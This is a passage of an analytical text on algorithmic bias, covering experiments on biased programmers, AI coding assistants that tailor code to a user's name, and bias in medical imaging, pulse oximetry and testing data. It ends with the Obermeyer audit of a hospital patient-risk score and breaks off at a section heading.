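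The bias could come partly from the people who build a system and partly from the data. Ordinary projects can't show how much each contributes, because the people who write the code often choose the data too. To separate the two effects, researchers have to assign data to programmers at random.

### An experiment on 400 engineers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) studied this question in *Biased Programmers?*, an experiment with about 400 machine learning engineers. Most were attending a bootcamp at a large university, where the task was a graded assignment, and 60 were more experienced freelancers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's scores on a maths test from the biographical details in a job application, then ran it on 20,000 new people, for a total of 8.2 million predictions. The scores came from an international survey of adult skills, so the researchers knew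 everyone's actual score.

They assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

- *Skewed data.* The training records were an unrepresentative sample.
- *Representative data.* The records had no such problem.
- *Skewed data and a reminder.* A short, non-technical note warned that algorithms can be biased.
- *Skewed data, a reminder and guidance.* These engineers also received a plain-language paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

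In their registered plan for the experiment, also called *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the skewed records as a "dataset of convenience". The people in it fitted social stereotypes about who is good at maths, so a program that learned from it would tend to underrate women.

The researchers compared the predictions with the real scores. They also ran a counterfactual test in which they swapped the candidates' gender. They could change gender directly because it was one of the inputs, whereas Bertrand and Mullainathan had to signal race through names.

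Most of the bias came from the skewed data. Women and minority engineers did not write less biased programs than their colleagues, and neither did engineers who showed little bias on a psychological test of how readily people associate careers with men rather than women. These results count against the idea that individual programmers' prejudices are the main problem.

They don't rule it out, though. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, roughly 20 people spread over four groups, so the experiment could reveal very little about them. The finding that data caused "most" of the bias also depends on how skewed the researchers chose to make the data. With a milder skew, the data would have accounted for less.

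The experiment also showed that the two explanations are hard to separate. Engineers with representative data spent more hours on their programs and responded more to the rewards offered. Cowgill and colleagues attribute a third of the benefit of better data to this extra effort. They suggest that an additional hour of work improves a program more when the data are good. If so, a team with poor data may reasonably stop early, and its model will be worse both because the data are poor and because the team did less work on it.

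### Different engineers, different mistakes

No group of engineers was less biased than another, but engineers from the same group tended to make the same mistakes. If one man's program overestimated a person's score, another man's program was likely to overestimate it too. Errors were less alike between men and women. The technology news site VentureBeat misinterpreted the findings and had to correct its headline and article, which now explains that individuals were about equally biased but men were more likely to repeat one another's errors.

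This matters when a team averages its members' predictions. Suppose two programs are equally accurate, each with errors of variance σ², and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2.

If each program's typical error (σ) is 20 points and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.8, the average of the two has a typical error of about 19 points, hardly better than either program alone. If ρ is 0.2, the typical error falls to about 15.5 points. Cowgill and colleagues found a similar improvement when they averaged across demographic groups.

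But averaging removes only errors that differ. If both programs underrate women by 10 points, so does their average. A mixed team may therefore be more accurate without being any fairer to women. The result fits Longino's argument for variety in general better than Harding's argument that some social positions offer a particular advantage, since no group did better alone. (Harding could reply that nobody measured whether the women had achieved a standpoint in her sense.)

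### Developers who made their own datasets

The developers in the Bengali study by Das and colleagues had made their own datasets, whereas engineers in an experiment work with whatever data they get. Das and colleagues trained two existing language models on each of the 19 datasets to judge a text's emotional tone. mBERT had learned from text in 104 languages, and BanglaBERT specialised in Bengali.

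Of the 38 resulting models, 61% gave more positive scores to sentences expressing a male identity and 24% to those expressing a female one. Likewise, 61% favoured Muslim identities and 24% favoured Hindu ones, while half favoured Bangladeshi identities and 26% favoured Indian ones. Most of the developers were male, Muslim and Bangladeshi, so at first sight the models seem biased towards their developers' own identities.

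Testing this requires developers with different backgrounds. Das and colleagues learned the backgrounds of the people behind only 12 datasets, and only gender allowed a real comparison. All of these developers were Bangladeshi, so there was no other nationality to compare. None was Hindu, and the test for religion compared Muslim developers with a single team that also included an agnostic.

| Who made the dataset | Models favouring women | Models favouring men | Neither |
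|---|---|---|---|
| Women (3 datasets) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Men (9 datasets) | 4 | 12 | 2 |

Men's datasets led to models that favoured men in 67% of cases, compared with 50% for women's datasets. The biased-programmer explanation predicts a difference in this direction, but the p-value was 0.77, so chance alone would often produce a difference at least this large.

With so few datasets, even a strong link could have gone undetected, so the failure to find one is very weak evidence that none exists. If two of the three women's datasets had led to models favouring women, and eight of the nine men's datasets to models favouring men, the pattern would look like good evidence that developers favour their own gender. But a standard exact test that counts each dataset once would give a p-value of about 0.13, above the usual 5% threshold.

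When Das and colleagues trained mBERT on two of the datasets, the resulting models favoured women, but BanglaBERT models trained on the same two datasets favoured men. The data and the people who made it were the same in both cases, so neither the datasets alone nor their makers' gender can explain the reversal. The direction of the bias depended on how each dataset combined with what the language model had already learned from other text.

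### How expectations affect which errors people catch

A programmer can also bias a result without being prejudiced against anyone. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested 1,036 applicants for research positions at the World Bank. The applicants first read about six real trials in which teaching children at their own level had improved their results, then analysed data from an invented trial of the same kind.

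As a trap, the data recorded missing test scores as 99. The accompanying notes explained this, but anyone who forgot to remove those values would get a false result. Ferman and Finamor randomly varied whether the first false result would show that the teaching helped, as the applicants expected, or that it did harm. In fact, the teaching had practically no effect. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to catch the mistake when it produced the surprising result that the teaching did harm.

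An engineer who expects women to do worse at maths might likewise see no reason to check a model that predicts it. If everyone on the team shares that expectation, nobody will check, which is the problem of shared assumptions that Harding described. Applying the experiment to engineers is an inference, because the applicants got their expectations from published research and not from a stereotype. But a shared belief could plausibly enter a system this way, through people who are trying to be accurate.

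### When an AI assistant writes the code

Programmers now often have an AI system write code for them, which gives their identity another way to affect the result. In *Biased or Personalized?*, Entezami and Endres (2026) had two older models, ChatGPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, build 800 websites, half of them personal sites and half online shops. The requests for each kind of site differed only in the name and age of the person asking, such as Emily, aged 24, or Robert, aged 71.

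The models produced different software for different people. Online shops for women had fewer files and less JavaScript, the code that makes a web page interactive. Personal websites for older people were more likely to have a photo gallery, and designs for men used more blue. The overall layout didn't differ significantly.

Women didn't necessarily get worse shops, because a program with fewer files can be easier to maintain. But they had asked for the same shop as men, and a woman's name doesn't imply that she wants a simpler one. She also might not notice that hers was simpler. Entezami and Endres also watched 20 people build personal websites with their own ChatGPT accounts, and the participants associated personalisation mainly with a site's content, and less with its design or code structure.

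This kind of bias is hard to attribute to either people or data alone. The assistant presumably learned its associations from data, but the programmer's identity triggers them, whatever the programmer believes. This could also complicate future studies of diverse teams. If women's programs differ from men's, researchers will have to find out whether the women made different decisions or their assistants responded to them differently.

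### What the experiments leave out

In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, the researchers decided what to predict, what to use as a label and where the data came from before the engineers wrote any code. The experiment therefore can't measure how much the people who make these choices contribute to bias. At CarCorp, by contrast, the team spent months deciding what a "good lead" was, and with the patient-risk score the damage came from the decision to predict spending.

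The finding that skewed data produce biased models also doesn't explain why people keep using skewed data. In a company, somebody picks the records, perhaps because they are cheap or already on the server. If those records are skewed, the bias comes from both the data and the person who thought they were good enough.

The engineers also had an unusually good reason to be fair. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua planned to grade them on how accurately they predicted scores for a representative population, so anyone who corrected the skew against women could expect a better grade. A developer whose employer tests the model on more of the same skewed records may get no reward for correcting the skew, and the correction may even make the model look less accurate. Developers' prejudice or indifference might matter more under those conditions.

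Such experiments can't detect the influence of a culture that all the participants share, because they only compare participants with one another. If everyone at the bootcamp had learned to reduce the average error but never to check the errors for men and women separately, this habit would affect programs written by men and by women equally. Researchers who compared the two sets of programs would find no difference, however much harm the habit did.

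The results count against the claim that bias comes from the prejudices of particular programmers, but they provide little evidence for or against the claim that it comes from a shared professional culture. They would look the same if that culture had no effect. To test for an effect, researchers would need to let AI engineers and people who learned to handle data in another profession, such as nurses or social workers, make the early decisions, and then compare the two groups.

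### Would more diverse teams help?

Cowgill and colleagues offer the best evidence for diverse teams, but they found a gain in accuracy from averaging separate programs. Real colleagues usually discuss a decision and then build one system. Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* by asking 27 pairs of software engineering students to plan an AI system for approving loans. Each pair rated 24 possible features from 1 (do not build) to 4 (high priority). Eight features would make the system fairer, eight were neutral, and eight, such as extra scrutiny for applicants from poor neighbourhoods, risked making it unfair.

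The researchers compared 13 pairs in which at least one student was LGBTQ with 14 pairs in which both were heterosexual.

| Average number per pair | Pairs with an LGBTQ member | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fair features given top priority (out of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Risky features rejected (out of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Both added together (out of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |

The paper's title claims much more than these results show. The total differs by less than half a feature out of sixteen, and the sample was too small to test whether chance could explain the difference. Pairs without an LGBTQ member gave top priority to more of the fair features. Pairs with an LGBTQ member may have been more alert to discrimination, as their written reasons suggest, or they may have given lower ratings in general. Their ratings of the neutral features would help show which explanation is right.

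The way the researchers formed the groups also limits what they could conclude. They paired the students at random and, for good ethical reasons, learned their sexual orientation only from private forms after the task. The two groups of pairs might therefore also have differed in gender, race or experience, any of which could have affected the ratings. The study is a reasonable first attempt, but it gives a company little basis for predicting what a more diverse team would do.

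### Reminders, training and a sense of responsibility

Cowgill and colleagues tested two simple forms of ethics training. One, a reminder about bias, made programs more accurate, but mainly by reducing the scatter in their errors rather than the bias. The reminder may have made the engineers more careful in general without telling them what to correct.

Engineers who understood the technical guidance succeeded in reducing bias, but most did not follow it. On the whole, engineers given the guidance wrote worse programs than those given only the reminder. These results don't show that the guidance would have worked for everyone who understood it, because the engineers who did were not randomly chosen and were probably more skilled or more conscientious to begin with.

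Training might also target programmers' attitudes. *'It wasn't me'* (Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons, 2024) describes an experiment in which 263 programmers in the United States read one of two short texts. One presented leading experts as agreeing that programmers share responsibility for fighting bias in AI. The other presented them as agreeing that a programmer's job is technical and that fairness is other people's concern. Participants then rated statements such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups."

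On a scale from 1 to 7, the average intention to correct bias was 5.36 after the first text and 4.72 after the second. Nearly all of the difference came from the half of the programmers who were more accepting of inequality between social groups. Their average was 5.02 after the first text and 3.71 after the second. The other half averaged 5.70 and 5.61.

This is mildly encouraging, because the people with the weakest intentions seemed the easiest to influence. But every participant read one text or the other, so we can't tell whether the first strengthened people's intentions or the second weakened them. Participants also answered just after reading what experts supposedly thought, so some may have given the answer that seemed expected. Above all, nobody wrote any code. Cowgill and colleagues found that even engineers given a reminder and instructions mostly failed to follow the instructions,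 so a stated intention is weak evidence of what a programmer will do.

### Positionality statements and participation

Some researchers now include a positionality statement, in which they describe their own social position so that readers can consider how it may have affected the work. Das and colleagues state that two of them grew up in Bengali communities, one in Bangladesh and one in India, and that the third is an American from an Indigenous group in Iraq. They add that all three are heterosexual men at North American universities.

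A statement like this can help readers decide what to look for. If they learn that no woman worked on the study, they might look more closely at how it handled gender. But none of these experiments tested whether writing such a statement makes a system less biased, and there is some reason to doubt it. Cowgill and colleagues found that engineers' demographic backgrounds were a poor guide to how biased their programs were, so a list of those backgrounds probably would be too. It would probably be more useful for researchers to explain which decisions they made, which alternatives they rejected and why. That would also avoid pressuring people to reveal private facts such as their sexual orientation, which Magalhães and colleagues thought they could not expect students to disclose on request.

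Participation goes further by giving the people a system will affect some say in its design. Das and colleagues recommend it for language technology, so that communities can negotiate which values a system should follow, but they did not test it. Dennison and colleagues studied services that relied on local specialists, but there were no similar services without such help to compare them with.

The case for participation is strongest for the early decisions that the experiments fixed in advance. A patient may not know how to correct for a skewed sample, but could easily point out that people who can't afford a doctor have low medical bills. To test whether consulting patients helps, researchers could give several teams the same hospital records and ask them to find the patients who most need extra care. They could randomly assign half the teams to consult patients before choosing what to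 predict, and compare how many teams in each half chose cost.

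## How do data from an unequal society reproduce its inequality?

Cowgill and colleagues skewed their engineers' maths data on purpose, but hospital data become skewed without anyone planning it. Hospital records depend on who can get to a doctor, whom researchers enrol, how well instruments work on different bodies, and whom doctors decide to test. Developers need to know which of these caused the skew, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, collecting more records helps if a group is mostly missing from the data, but not if the model is predicting the wrong thing.

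### Predicting spending in place of need

Label choice bias is unequal treatment that arises because the chosen label relates differently to the real target in different groups. Suppose a health system spends $1,000 per unit of need on people who get all the care they should. Some people get only part of it, so a patient's spending is

spending = $1,000 × need × access,

where access is the share of the needed care that the patient receives. Access is 1.0 in group A and 0.8 in group B, perhaps because people in group B live further from a clinic or can't take time off work. A hospital offers extra help to everyone whose predicted spending is at least $9,000.

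| Units of need | Spending in group A | Spending in group B | Who gets extra help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $9,000 | $7,200 | Group A only |
| 10 | $10,000 | $8,000 | Group A only |
| 11.25 | $11,250 | $9,000 | Both groups |

A patient from group A qualifies with 9 units of need, but one from group B has to reach 11.25. The patient-risk score likewise required greater need from one group than from another.

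The model in this example could predict everyone's spending exactly and still be unfair. More data or a better algorithm would only make it more accurate at predicting the wrong thing. Developers could in principle divide each prediction by the patient's access to care, but they rarely know how much access a patient has, and access varies among people in the same group. Using a label closer to need, such as the number of illnesses a patient has, is usually more practical, although the records will also lack illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed.

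### Too few patients from one group

Suppose a dataset contains scans of 900 patients from group A and 100 from group B. Every scan shows the same kind of spot, which means disease in group A but is harmless in group B. A simple model has to classify the spot the same way for everyone. Classifying it as disease produces 100 errors, while classifying it as harmless produces 900. Training favors fewer errors, so the model learns to classify the spot as disease. It is then 90% accurate overall but wrong about every patient in group B.

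Doubling the dataset in the same proportions wouldn't help, because the choice would then be between 200 errors and 1,800. A more flexible model could learn both meanings if something else in the scans distinguished the two groups and the dataset had enough examples from group B.

The best-known evidence of unequal errors in medical imaging comes from *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, by Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021). They trained neural networks on 707,626 chest X-rays from three American collections. The networks learned to recognise various diseases and to mark an image "no finding" if it showed none of them. The researchers counted how often a network gave "no finding" to patients whose records listed a disease. A hospital that used such a network to decide whom a doctor should see first would send these patients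 to the back of the queue.

Only the Boston collection recorded race and insurance. In that collection, the networks missed disease more often in women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. They often missed disease even more frequently in people who belonged to two of these groups. For example, they missed it more often in Hispanic women than in White women. The same groups had fewer false alarms, so besides being less accurate for these patients, the networks were biased toward classifying them as healthy.

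Small samples could explain part of this. About 2% of the Boston images came from people under 20, 6% from Hispanic patients and 9% from Medicaid patients. But 48% came from women, and the networks did not consistently do worst on the smallest combinations of groups. In a collection from a research hospital run by the National Institutes of Health, the networks missed more disease in men than in women.

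Such a pattern could also arise because disease is more common in some groups than in others. The invented admission score that illustrated calibration shows the same pattern. A hospital that acts only on the higher score misses 80 of the 200 people in group A who later need admission (40%), but only 40 of the 400 in group B (10%), because fewer people in group A are at high risk. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues similarly found that a network's "healthy" label on an X-ray was less likely to be wrong for a young person than for an older one, since fewer young people were ill. The researchers still want networks to miss disease equally often in each group, because a group whose sick members go untreated more often is worse off whatever the reason.

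The labels are another possible cause. Software extracted them from doctors' written reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for every group. The doctors may also have missed disease more often in some groups.

Newer models can learn without such labels. CheXzero, for instance, learns by matching X-rays with doctors' reports on them. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared CheXzero with three experienced radiologists on 666 images from Stanford. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists, or more accurate, on the three conditions the researchers highlight. But the share of disease cases it missed varied more between groups than the radiologists' did, especially between White men and Black women.

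The comparison with radiologists is useful because hospitals have to choose between a model and the doctors they already have, but it includes few Black patients. About 5% of the images in Stanford's full collection came from Black patients. If the test images had the same mix, only about 36 came from Black patients, and fewer still showed any one disease. The evidence for a difference between men and women is stronger. Yang and colleagues examined 48 kinds of finding in a much larger Spanish test set, and CheXzero's rate of missed cases differed between the sexes by more than five percentage points for 31 of them.

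Samples can also be unequal in ways that a count of patients would not reveal. In 2026, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, presented G-AUDIT, a tool that checks a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives an example of the problem. If a dataset combines skin photographs from a cancer clinic and a general clinic, the cancer clinic's may more often include a ruler, because its doctors measure tumours. A model can then learn to associate rulers with cancer, and may miss a cancer in a smartphone picture without one. In the image dataset they tested, the researchers found the highest risk of bias in the images' height, width and year of collection. G-AUDIT identifies shortcuts that a model could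 take, so developers still have to test whether their own model takes them.

### Instruments that work less well on some bodies

A balanced sample can still produce biased results if its measurements are wrong for one group. Suppose a doctor gives oxygen to anyone whose blood oxygen reads 92% or less, using a device that is accurate for group A but reads two points too high for group B. Each group has 100 patients with low oxygen, 20 at each percentage point from 88% to 92%. The doctor treats all 100 in group A. In group B, the patients at 91% and 92% read 93% and 94%, so the doctor misses 40 of them. The small error affects this many patients because their oxygen levels are close to the threshold. A model trained on the device's readings would also classify those 40 patients as healthy.

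Pulse oximeters have a fault of this kind. The device clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Blood absorbs the two in different proportions depending on whether it carries oxygen, so the device can estimate the oxygen level from the light that gets through. Melanin, the pigment in skin, interferes with the estimate. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, attribute the error to light sources that emit a range of wavelengths, and calculate that single-wavelength sources could reduce it.

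In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five oximeter models that England's National Health Service had given covid patients to use at home. They compared more than 11,000 readings from 903 intensive care patients with blood samples from an artery, the most reliable measure of blood oxygen. They measured skin tone with an instrument, whereas many earlier studies had relied on race or colour charts. At the same true oxygen level, the devices read on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin.

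This small difference had a large effect on missed cases. The health service told patients at home to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. When the true level was 92% or lower, the devices showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of readings for patients with lighter skin, depending on the model, and in 7.6% to 62.2% for patients with darker skin. Patients with darker skin had fewer false alarms. The rates may be different at home, because critically ill people often have poor circulation in their fingers, which can make the error worse.

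Two other analyses counted missed cases differently, and both found a gap of about three to one. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, summarises an analysis from *The New England Journal of Medicine* in which readings of 92% to 96% hid a true level below 88% in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) reports that readings of 90% or more hid a lower true level in 18.9% of observations for people with dark skin, 6.2% for medium skin and 6.6% for light skin.

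It is less clear how much harm this does. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review of the research, found that patients whose low oxygen went unnoticed generally did worse than other patients. But it found too few comparable studies to draw firm conclusions about racial differences in the resulting harm.

Subtracting a couple of points from Black patients' readings would not fully solve the problem. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) argues that the errors differ between Black and White patients in spread as well as average. If one group's readings vary more around the true value, correcting the average still leaves more of that group with falsely reassuring readings. Race is also a poor guide to an individual's skin tone.

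Regulators could require better devices, but so far they have required little. The current international standard requires tests on only ten people, who can have any skin tone. It uses a single measure of overall accuracy, and Martin and colleagues found that this measure hardly reflected the differences in missed cases. In 2013, the US FDA recommended that manufacturers test their devices on people with a variety of skin tones. The trade magazine Sleep Review describes a study of the documents with which the agency cleared oximeters for sale. Only 25% of those since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour.

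In January 2025 the FDA proposed stricter recommendations, with tests on at least 150 participants and a limit on how much a device's error may vary with skin tone. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is still a draft, marked "Not for implementation". Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made the final version a second-tier priority for fiscal year 2027.

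The draft may also be too lenient. Martin and colleagues point out that the draft would allow a difference of 1.5 percentage points across a wide range of skin tones, which is roughly the largest difference they found among their five devices. The FDA expects that some oximeters already on sale could meet the new criteria without significant changes.

### When records decide who gets the next test

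A model can also influence the records used to train later models. Suppose a clinic serves two groups, A and B, each with 1,000 people, and 10% of each group has a disease. The clinic randomly selects 500 people from group A and 250 from group B for testing.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Tests | 500 | 250 |
| Recorded cases | 50 | 25 |
| Cases missed | 50 | 75 |
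| Next year's tests, shared out by recorded cases | 500 | 250 |

Group A has two-thirds of the recorded cases, so it gets two-thirds of next year's 750 tests. If the disease stays equally common in both groups, the clinic will again find 50 cases in group A and 25 in group B. This can repeat indefinitely, with the records seeming to justify the policy each year. If the clinic tested only the group with more recorded cases, group A would get all 750 tests and group B's cases would disappear from the records.

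The clinic could discover its mistake by dividing cases by tests, which gives 10% for both groups. Real hospitals can't rely on this check because doctors choose whom to test. If doctors tested people in group B only when the patients looked very ill, a higher share of group B's tests would be positive even if the disease were equally common in both groups.

Developers often make the problem worse by recording everyone without a test as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) notes that many models for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are trained on data labeled this way. If the clinic's untested patients were recorded as healthy, the disease would appear to affect 5% of group A and 2.5% of group B. A model that could tell the groups apart would predict half the risk for people in group B, and doctors who trusted it would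 test them even less.

Unequal testing doesn't always have this effect. If nothing in the inputs distinguished the groups, the model would give everyone the same risk, 3.75%, which is equally too low for both groups. Chang and colleagues proved more generally that unequal testing causes no gap in a model's performance if two groups have the same distribution of inputs and the inputs relate to disease in the same way in both. They consider these conditions unlikely in practice, and their simulations showed that gaps can appear when the groups differ.

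Hospitals test similar Black and White patients at different rates. In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) compared Black and White emergency patients at hospitals in Boston and Ann Arbor, matching them on age, sex, main complaint and how urgent a nurse had judged the case. In Boston, 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients had a blood culture, which tests for infection in the blood. But Black patients were more likely to have a troponin test, which checks for heart damage (19.3%, compared with 17.2% of White patients). The differences in Ann Arbor were similar.

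A model trained on these records to predict infections might therefore underestimate the risk for Black patients, and one trained to predict heart damage might underestimate the risk for White patients. The gaps are much smaller than in the invented clinic, but the Boston records are part of one of the datasets researchers use most often to train medical models.

Chang and colleagues documented unequal testing that could start a feedback loop, but they did not study whether a model trained on these records changed who got tested when used in a hospital. They also could not tell why the testing rates differed. Doctors may have failed to order tests that Black patients needed, or ordered unnecessary ones for White patients. If the extra tests found no disease, the records would not be missing any cases, and a model would not learn a false difference in risk.

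### Why deleting race doesn't help

All of these problems can arise without race as an input. The networks that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues tested were given only X-rays. Deleting race from a patient's file doesn't remove information about race from the other data. Judy Gichoya, Imon Banerjee and colleagues showed in 2022 that AI models could identify patients' self-reported race from medical images. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection*, which discusses an earlier version of their paper, explains that differences in age or tissue density could not account for the result. The models could identify race even from images so degraded that experts could not recognise them as medical images.

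Yang and colleagues found the same ability in CheXzero, although nobody had trained it to recognise race. They fed its internal numbers into a simple formula and measured how well the formula identified Black patients. It scored 0.78, which means that it would rank a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen patient of another race 78% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and three radiologists who looked at the same images did only slightly better.

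A few ordinary measurements can reveal race. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs*, trained models to predict race from the heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen level of Black and White intensive care patients. The best model scored 0.74 on the same scale. When the researchers left out blood pressure, models scored 0.72 with oxygen readings from pulse oximeters but only 0.60 with readings from arterial blood. Much of the information about race therefore seems to have come from the oximeters, whose errors depend on skin colour.

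Yang and colleagues found that CheXzero's internal numbers contain information about race, and they suggest that this could explain its unequal errors. But their test doesn't show that CheXzero uses this information when it looks for disease. It might not, just as a doctor can know a patient's name without letting it affect the diagnosis. A better test would change the information about race inside the model and check whether the diagnosis changes too. This is difficult because the same internal numbers may carry information about both race and disease. A model could also make unequal errors without detecting race at all, if the labels are wrong or disease is rarer in one group.

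Deleting race from the data also makes these problems harder to find. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues could check for racial gaps only in the Boston collection, because the other two didn't record race. Hospitals could equalise the rates of missed disease by setting a different threshold for each group, but they would need to know which group each patient belonged to. The researchers say this remedy is also difficult because racial categories have unclear boundaries and some combinations of groups are too small to yield a reliable threshold.

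### When a model reproduces, amplifies or reduces a disparity

Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups are ill, but because of unequal testing, the records show 10% in the first group and 8% in the second. A model that predicts 10% and 8% reproduces the disparity. A model whose predictions are further apart amplifies it, and one whose predictions are closer together reduces it. A treatment threshold can amplify the disparity even when the model only reproduces it. If everyone in a group gets the same score and the hospital treats people who score at least 9%, it will treat everyone in the first group and no one in the second.

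The chest X-ray study provides evidence of amplification. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took their labels from doctors' reports, so they counted a disease as missed by a network only if a doctor had reported it. If the network also learned to miss the kinds of patient whom doctors miss, a hospital that replaced its doctors with the network would add new errors to the old ones. The labels don't reveal whether it did, because patients whom the doctors missed are labelled healthy.

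A model may reduce a disparity if its inputs don't contain the original error. *Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) describes a neural network that estimates blood oxygen from a person's breathing, which isn't affected by skin colour. The network was trained to match pulse oximeter readings, which were higher on average for Black subjects than for White subjects, but its own estimates differed less between the two groups.

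More similar estimates aren't necessarily more accurate, though. Suppose an oximeter is right for one group and reads two points too high for another group of the same size. A network that can't tell the groups apart may learn to read one point too high for everyone. That would remove the disparity, but it would only halve the second group's error and would give the first group an error it didn't have before. Researchers would need to compare the network's estimates with measurements from arterial blood to find out whether it had corrected the error or only spread it across both groups.

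Developers can also reduce a disparity by choosing a better label. Black patients with knee arthritis often report more pain than White patients whose X-rays radiologists grade as equally severe. In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a model on knee X-rays to predict the pain patients reported instead of the radiologist's grade. Its predictions accounted for more of the racial difference in pain than the standard grades did. A model trained on the same X-rays to copy the grades would probably have missed whatever the radiologists missed.

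## What did the best-known audit of a health care algorithm find?

Ziad Obermeyer, a doctor and health policy researcher, also worked on the knee study. Two years earlier, in 2019, he, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan had published an audit that showed how much the choice of label can matter. It examined the patient-risk score that hospitals used to choose people for extra care. The researchers did not name the product, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, which Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, sold to hospitals.

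### What the score was for

A high-risk care management programme gives patients with complicated illnesses a team of dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their own doctors. Such programmes are expensive and have few places. Ideally, a hospital would compare how each patient would do with and without the programme. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and developers use the cost of a patient's care to measure need. Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether cost is a good measure of need, but mostly accepted the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most.

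Hospitals and insurers in the United States were applying tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. Obermeyer said in a 2023 Commonwealth Fund podcast interview, *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, that the company's own estimate for this one product was 70 million.

### What the auditors could see

Obermeyer and colleagues were independent of the developer and had the inside access they needed to look for the cause of a disparity. They worked with a large academic hospital that used the score and whose records included laboratory tests as well as diagnoses. They did not contact the developer until they had finished.

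The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. All had insurance, 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65. Patients who described themselves as Black counted as Black even if they also gave another race or ethnicity, while the White group left out anyone who gave another. This made the comparison clear, but it kept the researchers from looking separately at, say, patients who were both Black and Hispanic.

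A quick check of the averages would have been reassuring.

| Average per patient per year | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score (percentile) | 50 | 52 |
| Medical spending | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Days in hospital | 0.50 | 0.78 |

Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses than White patients but only 12% more spending. Their scores were slightly higher, so an auditor who looked only at scores and spending might have mistakenly thought the score favoured them.

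### Sicker at the same score

At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified people for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8.

A count of illnesses treats mild and severe diabetes alike, so Obermeyer and colleagues also compared test results. Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher, and a standard measure of long-term blood sugar was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier medical studies, differences of that size correspond to death rates 7.6% and 30% higher, respectively.

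The researchers ran a simulation to show how the disparity affected who was selected. They took a White patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure is the audit's most quoted result. It comes from a simulation that relied on the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no hospital could know when choosing patients. The figure therefore describes the size of the disparity, and a hospital should not expect to achieve it with a better score.

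### Right about cost

The score predicted spending almost equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, however, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients. When the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap was still $1,144. Race was not an input, but the previous year's costs were, so a patient who had received little care was likely to get a low score.

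Black patients also had a different mix of costs, with lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. This is roughly what one would expect if they were getting care later, after their illnesses had worsened.

Lack of insurance can't explain the gap, since everyone was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty explains part of it, because insured patients may still lack transport or childcare, or be unable to leave work. Relations with doctors may explain another part. In an earlier experiment, other researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. The audit could not show how much each cause contributed.

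### Three labels from the same records

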